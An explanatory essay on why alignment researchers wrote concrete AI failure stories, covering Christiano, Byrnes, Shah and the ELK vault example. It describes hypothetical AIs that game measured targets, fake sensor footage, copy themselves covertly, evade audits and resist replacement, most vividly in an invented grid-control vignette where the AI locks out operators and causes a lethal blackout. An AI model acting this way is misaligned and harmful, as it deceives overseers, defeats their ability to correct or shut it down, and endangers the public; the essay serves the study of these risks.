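# The case for writing concrete AI alignment failure stories

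## What is a concrete failure story, and who asked for more of them?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its designers or users intend. The field grew out of a worry that a very capable system with the wrong aims could do lasting damage to humanity, and much of its early writing described that worry in general terms. Between about 2019 and 2022, some alignment researchers argued that this was not enough and asked for failure stories. A failure story describes a sequence of events by which a misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, in enough detail that a reader can question each step.

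Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, not how well it does it. Misreading a scan for lack of data is an ordinary mistake for a diagnostic program. The program has an alignment problem if it reads the scan correctly but then reports whatever earns the best rating from the hospital, and that problem would be worse in a more capable version.

Researchers commonly sort such problems into outer alignment failures, in which the AI pursues the objective its developers trained it on but that objective was wrong, and inner alignment failures, in which the AI learns a goal different from the training objective. Steven Byrnes's *My AGI Threat Model* (2021) defines the distinction more exactly for reinforcement learning, in which a program receives numerical rewards for its behaviour. The outer problem is that the reward function, the code that hands out the rewards, may differ from what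 people want. The inner problem is that the value function, the program's learned estimate of which things are worth pursuing, may differ from the reward function. Suppose developers penalise a system for every lie they detect. The penalties fit "do not lie" and "do not get caught lying" equally well, so the system may learn either. Byrnes doubted that the split helps much in finding solutions, since the remedies he thought most promising cut across both categories, but it is still useful for sorting stories.

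Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff can finish inside one laboratory before anyone outside notices. In a slow takeoff, companies, courts and governments have years to react, so the author of a failure story has to explain why they didn't, or why their reaction failed.

### One failure at three levels of detail

An invented example shows what the detail adds. At its most abstract, the claim is that a misaligned AI seeks power.

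The next level adds a mechanism. Developers train a system to keep some reported number low. The system can do this more reliably by controlling the reports and the equipment behind them than by doing good work, so training strengthens behaviour that secures control. The system would lose that control if it were replaced, so it acts to prevent its replacement.

A story puts the mechanism somewhere in particular:

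> In 2031 three European grid operators license Ballast, a program that decides minute by minute which power stations run. Its vendor trained it to minimise the outage minutes that operators report to their regulators. Reported outages halve. Regulators start fining the operators that do worse, and by 2033 Ballast runs the grids of nineteen countries, whose operators have laid off their human dispatchers. In May 2034 an engineer in Rotterdam finds that Ballast has been logging faults as planned maintenance, and that there are copies of it on substation computers where nobody installed it. The vendor retrains it to stop doing both, and auditors find no further sign of either where they check. The engineer still asks for a shutdown. Her employer refuses, because nobody on the staff can still run the grid by hand and a botched handover in winter would kill people. Late in 2035 the operators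 agree to replace Ballast the following spring. In January, in the coldest week of the year, it locks them out of the substations, cuts power to the cities where engineers are installing its successor, and logs the cuts as planned maintenance. Heating, water and hospitals fail with the electricity, and the blackout lasts eleven weeks.

Readers can now question specific details, such as whether a regulator would tolerate a grid with no human dispatchers, whether a scheduling program could copy itself onto substation hardware without setting off an alarm, and why retraining removed the bad habits only where the auditors looked. A power engineer could settle the first two questions, but would have had little to contribute on whether misaligned AI seeks power. The story also shows an outer failure, because reported outage minutes were a poor proxy for a working grid. With a small change, it would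 show an inner failure instead. The vendor would measure outages honestly, but the program would learn to pursue control of the grid because control and low outages always went together in training.

Published arguments exist at all of these levels. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues from premises. The first is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that make and carry out plans and that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann describe a mechanism. They argue that if developers train an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can match or surpass people across a wide range of tasks) the way they train today's most capable models, it could learn to act deceptively because deception earns more reward, acquire misaligned goals that carry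 over to new situations, and pursue those goals by seeking power. Neither argument relies on specific people or dated events.

### Threat models, vignettes and forecasts

Several related terms overlap with "failure story", and the people who used them did not clearly distinguish them. Rohin Shah's talk *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* defines a threat model as a development model, which describes how people come to build AGI, combined with a risk model, which describes how that AGI leads to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. Shah called a threat model a story when he announced the talk, and so did Pfau, Multicore and Quinn in *Threat Models*, an index page on the discussion site LessWrong. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose stories became the usual examples of the form, did distinguish the two. When a reader asked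 him in spring 2021 why so few concrete threat models existed, he answered about concrete stories and remarked that threat models were somewhat broader.

Christiano's usage fits the origin of "threat model" in computer security, where it means a description of what an attacker can do and wants to do. For example, the attacker might know one or two unpatched flaws, have an accomplice inside without administrator rights, and want to steal data. Many different break-ins would fit that description, and a story describes one of them. Christiano's usage also fits later practice in alignment. *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022) includes Carlsmith's argument among its threat models, although that argument uses premises about what AI will be able to do rather than narrating a sequence of events.

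AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses "vignette" to mean a short, concrete and plausible future history. Its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) set out to check whether abstract views have plausible concrete versions. These views included proposals for a safe outcome as well as hypotheses about extinction, so a vignette can end well.

A failure story, unlike a forecast, doesn't have to describe what its author thinks will probably happen. Christiano opened *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (spring 2021) by saying that alignment was somewhat harder in the story than he expected, society handled AI more competently, and the outcome was worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. Some vignettes are much closer to forecasts. In *What 2026 looks like*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) described the most realistic future he could at that level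 of detail, though he fully expected the world to diverge from it quickly.

### Christiano's "What failure looks like"

Most later writers took Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) as their starting point. It describes, in two parts, a failure that Christiano thought more realistic than the stereotyped AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. In the first part, machine learning makes it far easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes or higher reported satisfaction, than goals they can't, such as fewer crimes or better lives. Companies, police forces and legislatures are guided by the measures. People grow richer for a while, but human reasoning gradually loses influence over where society is heading, and there may be no moment at which everyone agrees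 that something has gone wrong. In the second part, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, and these score well because performing well helps them gain it. They make themselves useful until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Then a shock arrives, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, and they stop cooperating.

The first part is close to an outer failure and the second to an inner one, though Christiano saw no sharp distinction between a measure that breaks down completely and a system that was never pursuing the measure. If takeoff were fast enough, however, he expected something nearer the stereotype, with the same basic problems occurring inside one AI lab instead of across the world.

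The post was influential, but it is closer to the mechanism of the grid example than to the story, with no named companies, countries or years. Christiano wrote there that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", which helps explain the choice. Some of the demand for more detail came from readers who already liked such stories. One later reviewer found the post compelling as a description of the future but agreed with other commenters that it was light on concrete details. Kokotajlo similarly complained that Christiano's stories in general gave no dates, no durations and hardly any numbers, though people seemed to find them helpful.

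### Who asked, and for what

The main requests, with the dates on which they became public, are these:

- **9 July 2020.** 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, published an interview with Ben Garfinkel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) titled *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Byrnes later credited Garfinkel with wanting a picture of the risk "grounded in reality". The conversation was about a year old by then, as Garfinkel noted in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*.
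- **14 February 2021.** Shah, who had recently joined DeepMind, gave his talk on threat models to an online gathering of readers of the blog Slate Star Codex; the date comes from the announcement, *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup*. He proposed threat models as a guide to choosing research, and told the audience that the field had no compelling examples yet.
- **25 March 2021.** Byrnes posted his own threat model as a reply to Shah and Garfinkel. He praised an earlier attempt by the researcher Richard Ngo but wanted something more specific. A day later Byrnes (2021) reposted it as *A case for AGI safety research far in advance*.
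- **Spring 2021.** Christiano described a way of working in which he tests each alignment proposal by looking for a plausible story of how it fails. He presented *Another (outer) alignment failure story* as the latest in "a long journey of gradually-improving stories".
- **15 June 2021.** Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes workshop*, invited people to an online event that he and Katja Grace were organising for AI Impacts on 25 and 26 June, where participants would write future histories and criticise one another's.
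- **6 August 2021.** Kokotajlo published the vignette he wrote for that workshop and hoped it would inspire more. His employer, the Center on Long-Term Risk, wanted a collection for its strategy discussions. In *What 2026 looks like* he also quoted the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted a trajectory that gave world GDP for every year up to an intelligence explosion, and who said he could not write a plausible one himself except for a ridiculously fast takeoff.
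- **12 October 2021.** AI Impacts put up a page for its vignettes project, with a small collection and an open-ended plan to revise drafts until readers stopped finding them unrealistic.
- **August 2022.** Ngo published a list of 26 pieces of work he wanted to see, *Some conceptual alignment research projects* (2022). The fourth was a takeover scenario, told simply as something that might happen and "not phrased as an argument", which would take in the main points of an existing essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He thought nobody could make the argument rigorously in so little space.
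- **2022.** Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting": answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world much like today's. His scenario followed an imaginary company, Magma, that expects to build such a system within about a year and can afford to delay release by 6 to 24 months for safety. He thought the field had probably put too little effort into analysing hypothetical futures of this sort.

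Hardly any of these people made the case in a separate post. Shah's twelve slides come closest, but they cover threat models in general. Kokotajlo gave his reasons in a few short paragraphs before a long story, Byrnes gave his in an introduction, and Ngo's request is one item in a list whose other items are mostly technical. Christiano discussed in a comment thread why such stories were scarce.

They did not all want the same thing. Ngo explicitly asked for a scenario in which AI takes over, and Christiano's method depends on stories that end badly. AI Impacts and Kokotajlo wanted plausible futures of every kind, with catastrophe as one possible ending, and Karnofsky wanted a setting specific enough to show which actions would help. Part of the case for failure stories therefore rests on arguments for writing detailed futures in general, which don't necessarily support writing detailed disasters.

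Even so, advocates keep claiming the same three benefits. One is that detail exposes hidden assumptions. Kokotajlo reported that trying to write a concrete example sometimes teaches the author that a possibility is more or less plausible than it had seemed, and AI Impacts hoped to identify abstract views that have no plausible concrete version.

A story also shows where an alignment plan fails. Christiano used stories this way to reject proposals. Shah had a related use in mind, judging a piece of research by how much it lowers the chance of the catastrophe in the threat model.

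The last concerns people outside the field, who may follow an argument about misaligned goals without being able to imagine what would happen. In *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, the Alignment Forum's index page for the genre, Dakara and Pfau describe the stories as a common way to make abstract risks "more tangible and relatable". Whether they do so depends on readers, and an author can't settle it by making the story more consistent.

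## Why should a story say how the AI is built as well as how it does harm?

Ben Garfinkel came to AI risk through Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the longest statement of what he called the classic argument. In that argument, someone builds a machine about as smart as a person, and a far smarter one soon follows. The machine pursues some goal, and almost any goal its makers give it differs subtly from what they want. If it pursues that goal well enough, it will gather resources and stop people from switching it off. The book convinced Garfinkel at first. By the time of the interview that Lempel and colleagues published, he had cut his estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe roughly tenfold.

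Garfinkel was bothered partly because nobody could describe the AI catastrophe, whereas people who worry about pandemics or climate change can explain fairly concretely what would happen. The standard illustration of AI risk was a machine that wrecks the world to make paperclips, and even the people who used it agreed that it was unrealistic. The argument also had little to do with how researchers build AI. Garfinkel regarded reinforcement learning as the main set of techniques for making advanced systems, but he recalled only about two paragraphs on it in Bostrom's discussion of how to give a machine goals.

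Garfinkel thought this distance from engineering had let doubtful assumptions go unexamined. One was the "brain in a box", a phrase he borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the other main author of the classic argument. In this scenario, AI hardly changes the world for years, and then within a day or a month somebody has a single program that roughly matches a person at every mental task. As far as Garfinkel could remember, *Superintelligence* never compared this with a gradual path. On that path, AI takes over one task after another, and the first program that can do everything appears among many that already surpass people at most things. Developers should then see small failures before large ones. For example, a robotic gripper had already learned to look as if it were holding an object when it wasn't.

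Garfinkel also objected to the argument that, because most goals would lead a very capable system to do something terrible, the system people eventually build will probably do something terrible. He gave the example of a plane with a hundred windows, each of which could be open or shut. Only one of the 2^100 combinations has every window shut, but nobody expects to board a plane with a window open, because engineers don't pick designs at random. Whether AI developers will end up with a dangerous goal depends on what their training process favours, and nobody can judge that without some account of the process.

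Garfinkel left open whether the risk was real. He compared the argument for it to a mathematical proof with a dubious assumption and some missing steps. The theorem may still be true, but nobody should treat it as settled.

### Two halves of a threat model

In a February 2021 talk, Shah gave researchers a way to find such gaps by asking for a development model and a risk model separately. He argued that researchers need a risk model to find solutions at all, and that a solution needs a development model to apply to real systems. He added that both models must use the same notion of AGI, though he deliberately left vague how powerful an AGI would be. Without that requirement, an author could explain how companies will build a language model, then how a relentless planner would take over the world, and never show that the language model would behave like the planner.

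He tested several familiar pictures of AI this way. A utility maximiser always picks the action that scores highest on a fixed measure of how good the outcome is. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error, and a language model learns by predicting missing words.

| Threat model | How people build the AI | How it does harm | Remedies a researcher can propose |
|---|---|---|---|
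| Utility maximiser | Blank | It makes plans, and these lead it to seek power, resources and its own survival | Build systems that don't maximise, or that avoid large side effects; learn the right goal from human behaviour |
| Deep reinforcement learning | A neural network learns from rewards | Blank | None yet |
| Language model | A neural network learns to fill in missing words | Blank | None yet |
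| Bad generalisation | A neural network trains on diverse tasks and develops general skills | The world changes; the system adapts and keeps its influence, but stops doing what people want | Train on the right objective; check which concepts the network has learned; search for cases where it generalises badly; choose data and network designs that generalise well; switch to a safe fallback in unfamiliar situations |

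The remedies for the utility maximiser give researchers plenty to work on. But Shah could not estimate how likely the danger was, because nothing in the model explained why anyone would end up with such a machine. He found deep reinforcement learning and language models plausible as routes to AGI, but for these he could not tell researchers what to fix.

Shah's own candidate was bad generalisation, and his example of a change in the world that could trigger it was a pandemic. He thought AGI would more likely than not come from neural networks trained on diverse data, and he counted both large language models and agents trained by deep reinforcement learning as examples. His account of the risk is still thin because it doesn't explain why people would fail to notice or correct a system that had stopped doing what they wanted. Without that failure, the result would be a damaging malfunction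 rather than a catastrophe. Even after presenting this model, Shah held that the field lacked compelling examples.

He did the exercise for the sake of the table's right-hand column. *Threat Model Literature Review* later judged threat models by much the same standard, which was how well they help researchers generate and rank projects. Christiano's method pairs a failure story with a particular algorithm, so it also requires saying both how the AI is built and how it does harm.

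### The machine Byrnes described

Byrnes was following Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles*, an earlier and less specific answer to the same call. In *My AGI Threat Model* he began with a diagram of a machine. It has four parts:

- The world-model predicts what would happen if the system did something.
- The value function judges how desirable that would be.
- The planner comes up with possible actions and chains of thought.
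- The reward calculator is code that programmers write, and its signals train the value function.

Suppose the value function rates "invent a better microscope" highly. The planner finds, using the world-model, that a smaller laser would make one possible, so the value function must start rating "invent a smaller laser" highly too. Nobody can list such subgoals in advance, so Byrnes assumed that the first three parts keep learning after deployment, which researchers call online learning. He expected a machine of this kind because it extends existing programs such as MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and because he believed that the human brain works in roughly the same way, which means neuroscientists might reach the design even if computer scientists didn't.

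Byrnes used the diagram to explain why the system's goals would drift away from its rewards. The reward calculator might check only whether someone has pressed a button or whether the answer to a maths problem is right. The value function rates concepts in the world-model, which don't correspond neatly to what the reward calculator checks. A person can like the idea that the universe is infinite, though nothing in the brain that detects pain or taste responds to infinity. The system therefore has to guess which concept deserves credit for a reward, and it can guess wrong. Byrnes gave the example of the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who had flu on a date and took the butterflies in her stomach as a sign that she had found true love.

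Several concepts may also share the credit for a reward and then conflict. Someone who wants both sweets and good health can throw out all the sweets when they aren't hungry, so that one desire disables the other. An AI's programmers might not be able to predict which of its desires would win. A concept's meaning can also change. A system that wants to do what its programmer wants may begin with a crude picture of the programmer as a single rational agent, then learn that people have contradictory wishes. After that, it's unclear what the system's goal refers to. Byrnes imagined such a shift happening after a deployed system had been scrupulously helpful for seven years. A system that understands its own training may also try to keep further rewards from changing its present goals, much as people put their phones across the room to avoid temptation.

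To get from this machine to a catastrophe he needed six assumptions, which he numbered:

1. The value function ends up misaligned at least some of the time, the system resists correction, and programmers who have it misbehaving in front of them may still not know how to fix it.
2. More and more groups can train such systems, and it is hard to monitor or prevent them.
3. Nobody has a widely accepted argument that a safe version is impossible.
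4. Nobody has an easy, low-risk way to check whether a proposed fix works.
5. A safer design doesn't exist, or would take many years and many new insights.
6. Once misaligned systems are improving and copying themselves across the internet, things may go very badly for humanity even if some people later build aligned ones.

In the story, Assumption 3 keeps people experimenting, even though it looks like good news. Each group has a plausible idea for a safe reward, and the only way to find out whether it will fail is to run the system. Byrnes expected worsening accidents over some number of years, with humanity unable to coordinate a halt, and then an accident that humanity could not reverse.

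Byrnes wrote that most possible value functions would lead a system to seek power, the same inference that Garfinkel had mocked with his example of aeroplane windows. But Byrnes also described how a system could end up with such a value function. A programmer who wants to stop climate change tries to build a system that does whatever the programmer wants. Through one of the errors above, the system comes to want an end to climate change for its own sake, and so has a reason to resist anyone who tells it to stop. Because the story includes this detail, a critic can argue about how often training produces that error.

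Garfinkel also objected that developers can't make a system useful without getting its goals roughly right. A cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust would rip open the sofa cushions to find more, and no one would sell it. People making the classic argument had never had to explain who would keep building a machine that nobody could sell. Byrnes agreed with Garfinkel that systems with crude rewards would be no good as robots or consumer products, but he thought researchers would build them anyway, because they would be very good for publishing papers, winning funding and improving the learning algorithms.

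### What readers disputed

One commenter found a mistake in the definition at the centre of the post. Byrnes had treated any difference between the value function and the reward function as misalignment, but in reinforcement learning the two are supposed to differ. The value of a situation *s* is the total reward the system can expect from there on:

V(*s*) = reward now + expected V(next situation)

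If the program earns reward for being high up, the top of a playground slide has a high reward but a low value, because the program will soon be at the bottom. The value function is aligned with the reward when it solves this equation, however different the two look. Byrnes conceded the point and promised to correct the wording. The inner problem remains after the correction, but it is now that the value function may mispredict future rewards. The commenter suggested worrying about the catastrophically bad mispredictions.

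Readers also doubted that the system would have to keep changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while in use. The same commenter pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had persuaded many researchers that a network trained once on enough varied data learns how to learn and needs no further weight changes. Byrnes admitted that many reasonable people held this view, but he kept his own. Another reader thought the disagreement mattered less than it seemed, because a company that keeps retraining and re-releasing its system would get the same effect in the medium term.

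Another reader went further and suggested that a language model could automate mathematics by predicting what a mathematician would write next. Byrnes replied that a program that only copies human chess moves plays about as well as humans, while one that learns from winning and losing plays much better. He expected that using GPT-3 to propose theorems would fail except on toy examples.

One reader objected to the worsening accidents as well, arguing that early systems would be too stupid to cause an accident that alarmed anyone, and that later ones would be clever enough to wait until they could win. Byrnes changed the time span in his post to the vaguer "some number of years". The same reader thought a misaligned AI was more likely to stay where it was, charm the institution that built it and gradually come to control it behind the scenes than to escape onto the internet.

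This reader also worried that sceptics could dismiss the whole account of the harm by replying that nobody will build AGI the way the story describes. To prevent that, somebody would need to explain that much of the account also applies to other kinds of AI. Shah, in a draft review he posted as a comment, disagreed with some details but called the story a good threat model to think about, mainly because it had a fairly concrete picture of the AI and a plausible account of both how it is built and how it does harm. He still wanted people to examine how plausible the picture was, because changing it could change which research was worth doing.

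### The 2021 machine in 2026

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which do not look much like Byrnes's diagram. Developers train them to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, then adjust them in a shorter phase called post-training. They don't start from random weights and learn common sense by acting in the world, as Byrnes assumed his machine would, and they don't keep rewriting their own weights as they work.

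Byrnes's 2021 predictions about the reward calculator were more accurate. He expected most developers to use something very simple, such as a reward for correct answers to maths problems, and some to try later to reward text that a human approves of. Both became standard parts of post-training, in which companies reward models for output that people rate highly and for results that a computer can check, such as a correct answer in maths or a program that runs. Both sides of the argument about automated mathematics were partly right, since developers started with a model that predicts human text, as the commenter had proposed, and added the learning from success that Byrnes thought necessary.

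Byrnes still holds to the diagram. He wrote in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that the "brain-like AGI" he worries about has more in common with MuZero than with language models. This put him in a small minority, as he guessed in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance saw language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Early in 2026 he told the podcast host Liron, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, that the branch of reinforcement learning he studied had become a "forgotten backwater". He also said that, if pressed to guess beforehand, he would have underestimated what language models could do.

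He defends the older picture with a claim about where an AI's abilities come from. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he says only two sources work in practice. A system can imitate skilled people, and then it tends to pick up their decency along with their skill. Or it can search for actions that bring about a result, and then it is ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent that. He places language models almost entirely in the first group. As evidence that the rewards in post-training add little, he mentioned to Liron a study in which models trained without those rewards attempted a problem a thousand times. One of the attempts usually contained the answer that the rewarded model gave right away. Picking one attempt out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information (2^10 is 1,024), while he credited the original training on text with hundreds or thousands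 of bits.

A commenter on the essay replied that developers keep increasing the share of reinforcement learning, so we may soon learn little about new models from studies of earlier ones. Byrnes himself had warned Liron that researchers outside the companies may not know the latest methods. His case therefore relies more on a thought experiment about whether millions of AIs, sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, would develop new sciences and industries, as humanity did starting from nothing. He thinks language models could not do this unless something kept selecting the ideas that work, and that this selection would slowly make them ruthless. Nobody can run the experiment. The development model began as a forecast about the next step in engineering, but it has become a claim about a later kind of AI, and evidence from current systems can do little to confirm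 or refute it.

Shah's broader model has fitted events better. A neural network that trains on diverse data and develops general skills is a fair description of a 2026 language model, but it would also have fitted several other machines. Because Shah committed to so little, readers had less to dispute. They could hardly have used his slide to start an argument about online learning or about what a value function is supposed to predict.

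Since 2021, the fifth of Byrnes's six assumptions, that no safer design would be available, has also become the most important. He defended it that year in a single sentence, arguing that people had no way to build AGI, so they would probably find one way before they found several. In 2026 he described language models as a kind of AI that comes out more or less nice. Liron, who shares much of his pessimism, admitted that coding agents which finish a job and wait for the next instruction had made him less sure that any capable AI would try to take over. For Byrnes's story to end as he wrote it, the safer design has to stop short of superintelligence or become dangerous on the way there.

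## Can a failure story show where an alignment plan breaks?

Byrnes's story gave readers a machine and a catastrophe to argue about. Paul Christiano wanted to use stories more narrowly, to test proposed remedies before anyone spent years building them. In March 2021 he described his research as alternating between thinking of an algorithm that might produce an aligned AI and thinking of a plausible story about how that algorithm fails.

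He looks for egregious misalignment, his term for when an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. A story can also rule out an algorithm by showing it is uncompetitive, meaning it costs so much more or works so much worse than an ordinary unsafe method that developers would not use it. Without this condition the exercise would be too easy, because an algorithm could pass by producing an AI that is safe but useless.

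The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Propose an algorithm, usually in a rough form that covers a whole family of methods.
2. Look for a story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or turns out uncompetitive. If no story comes to mind, specify the algorithm more fully, because a precise algorithm is easier to attack.
3. Add detail to the story and check whether the details contradict each other or anything known about the world.
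4. If the story survives, change the algorithm or replace it. If the story collapses, look for another.

When Christiano can't think of any more algorithms, he goes back to the stories and examines them more closely. Sometimes this leads him to adopt an explicit assumption about the world and throw out every story that violates it.

Most techniques for avoiding misalignment depend on facts about neural networks, such as what they learn, how they generalise and how they change as they grow. Christiano wanted an algorithm that would work however those facts turned out, so he tested his ideas against the worst case he could make plausible. This is a much stricter test, but he thought it might make the research easier. A single failure story is enough to reject an algorithm, which is faster than working out how the algorithm will behave in practice. An algorithm that has to work everywhere also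 has to work in simple, extreme cases, which a researcher can reason about on paper. The researcher also doesn't need to know what AI will look like in ten years.

### Three algorithms and the stories that broke them

Christiano gave three examples, each meant to repair the one before.

He began with human feedback. An AI receives video from cameras and sends commands to motors. One model learns to predict what the cameras will show after any series of commands. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and another model learns to predict the ratings. Once the models are trained, the AI searches for the plan whose predicted video would get the highest rating.

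Now suppose the video model can predict the world better than the raters can. Some plans will gain the AI influence in ways that the model predicts but no person can see. The AI could use that influence to take control of the cameras and show fake footage, which can look better than anything that could really happen. Because the search picks the plan whose footage looks best, it picks one that covertly gathers resources and fakes the footage.

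Christiano thought this would probably happen eventually, but he was far from certain and thought it might take a long time. He only needed a story that didn't contradict anything he knew. He tested it by adding detail, and it still made sense. In the more detailed version, the AI might write settings files with security holes that people can't recognise, and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. If the developers had asked for the design of a new computing cluster, the attacker could corrupt the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance.

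Iterated amplification is a way to give the raters in that story the help they needed. People train AI assistants to help them evaluate a plan, for instance by pointing out consequences they had missed. The assistants break a hard question into smaller ones until each is easy enough for a person to check. Christiano grouped several other proposals with it, including debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

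His story against the whole family concerns knowledge that nobody can break into pieces. An AI learns how the world works from an enormous number of videos by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. The resulting model predicts what cameras will show and what happens off screen, such as what code is running on a particular computer. But the search that found this model was much larger than any reasoning the AI can do in use, and it produced too many intermediate results to store, so the assistants have nothing to divide up and check. Developers who don't use the model because they distrust it will lose to competitors who do. If they use it, they face the problem of faked footage again, because computers off screen may be hacking the cameras and amplification doesn't give anyone access to what the model predicts about those computers. In a newsletter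 summary of the argument, Rohin Shah offered a simpler version, in which an AI learns a language from a large amount of text and then seeks power whenever it works in that language, without its overseers being able to tell.

Imitative generalisation was supposed to close this gap. Developers no longer accept whichever model predicts the videos best. They search among models that a person can understand, perhaps with help from assistants, and choose one that seems plausible to the person and also lets the person predict the videos. One can write the score of a candidate model as

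score = log(plausibility to the person) + log(probability that the person, using the model, assigns to the videos)

A person who has such a model should be able to tell whether somebody is hacking the camera.

In Christiano's story against it, the AI learns to model the world as atoms, and predicts human behaviour by simulating the atoms in people. It can easily get the videos from this model by reading the bits off the simulated computer that stores them. Any model that lets a person predict the videos has to include all the facts about atoms, but not the facts that link atoms to people, cameras or robberies. Adding those facts would lower the first term of the score, because a longer list of claims is less plausible, without changing the second term. So the search leaves them out, and the person can predict every pixel but can't say whether the camera shows what really happened.

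Christiano then added detail and found that the story was impossible. The AI was supposed to simulate, atom by atom, a world that included the computer running the simulation. That computer's memory would have to hold a full record of itself and the rest of the world, and no memory has room for that. Christiano wrote that he could breathe "a temporary sigh of relief".

It was temporary because Christiano could repair the story. The AI can't simulate everything in detail, so it must treat some parts of the world at a high level. But its concepts could still be lower-level than the ones people use, or they could be simpler than ours but alien. Again, nothing in the search would favor keeping the facts that connect those concepts to ours. He kept looking for contradictions, found none, and concluded that something like this could probably happen.

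Of all the stories, this one shows most clearly how detail helps. The worry that an AI's concepts might not match ours was too vague to check, but the atomic version was precise enough that people could find a mistake in it. Finding that mistake showed that the danger lay in the gap between the two sets of concepts, and that atoms were not essential. The repaired story is less vivid but applies to many more systems, including neural networks that nobody expects to simulate physics.

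The procedure favours the attacker, who can try another version of a story whenever one turns out to contain a contradiction, and needs only one version to survive to defeat the algorithm. Christiano accepted that his stories would get strange as he made them more concrete. He wanted to reject a story for contradicting a clear assumption about reality, which a researcher could then state and examine, and never just for sounding odd.

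### What would count as success

Christiano gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding an algorithm for which nobody can think of a plausible story of how it leads to egregious misalignment. He didn't regard this as a proof of safety. At best, he expected convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break the algorithm, followed by a practical effort far larger than the theoretical one.

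He would also have counted finding a general reason for failure as a victory. If every algorithm failed in some story, he would try to combine the stories into one that explained why alignment might be impossible, or at least into a simple hard case that anyone proposing a solution would have to address. He found this hopeful because researchers in theoretical computer science often either solve a problem or come to understand what makes it unsolvable. He also thought there was about an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experiments would matter.

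Many people told him that the AI systems in his stories were absurd, since no real network would simulate physics or deduce theorems from a fixed list of axioms. He replied that a capable system will probably do some things like deduction or simulation, along with many messier things. He knew of no alignment technique that depended on this messiness to work, so he doubted that a technique that failed on the simple system would succeed on the more complicated one.

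### How much detail is enough?

Shah liked the habit of keeping a particular algorithm in mind, but he couldn't see what would stop someone from finding a failure story for every algorithm. He wrote one that seemed to work against any of them. Developers train a model to do some task, but fail to consider some circumstance when they design the training. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they considered but fails in the one they missed, and then that circumstance occurs. Shah couldn't say what the circumstance would be, especially if the designers had powerful assistants to think of things for them. But no set of precautions covers everything, so there must be some way to fill in the blanks, and Christiano's definition of a plausible story seemed to require only that.

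Christiano answered that this was more or less where he starts. He then asks why the rule would make the AI kill people in that circumstance, because a story has to end with something bad happening. He would first say what kind of model the training produced, which has to behave well in training and plausibly turn lethal elsewhere. Then he would try to refute his own story, for example by showing that some harmless model would score better in training or be easier to learn. He can ask for more detail about any part, but he can't specify a billion parameters one at a time. So he asks a limited number of times and, if the story still holds up, accepts it as plausible enough.

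Shah said they didn't really disagree. He just couldn't reproduce the judgement about when to stop, so he didn't think he could use the method himself.

The two kinds of story differ in what a designer can do about them. The story about hacked cameras points to a repair, which is to find out what the model predicts about events off screen. After hearing Shah's story, a designer can only resolve to consider more circumstances. Whether a story points to a repair is a usable test of whether it has enough detail. This is not quite the test Christiano proposed, and it doesn't settle whether the story is plausible.

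Christiano conceded that "plausible" was vague, and compared his position to the early days of modern cryptography. Cryptographers then worked, in effect, by telling stories about how someone might learn something about your secret. They gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security, which roughly requires that an eavesdropper with realistic computing power learn nothing useful about a message from its encrypted form. Such definitions let one researcher attack another's scheme without sharing the other's intuitions.

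The comparison with theoretical computer science supports the method only if alignment research also moves past telling stories. Christiano acknowledged that most of theoretical computer science does this quickly. It also has an easier subject. A theorist who thinks an algorithm will run slowly on a network of two dense clusters joined by two links can write down every node and link if challenged, but nobody can write down the whole world in which an AI takes over.

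### The diamond in the vault

The longest demonstration of the method is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published that December by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that Christiano runs. It reduces the problem of faked footage to a diamond in a vault. An AI called the SmartVault operates a building full of sensors and moving parts that guard the diamond. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a given series of actions, and the AI carries out actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of those actions are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

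If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft, it must contain information about the trick. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting that information out by training the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

The obvious approach is to attach a second output, the reporter, to the predictor and train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the footage would believe. People are right on the easy cases, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. Their answers differ only in the cases that matter, when the trick is good enough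 to fool people.

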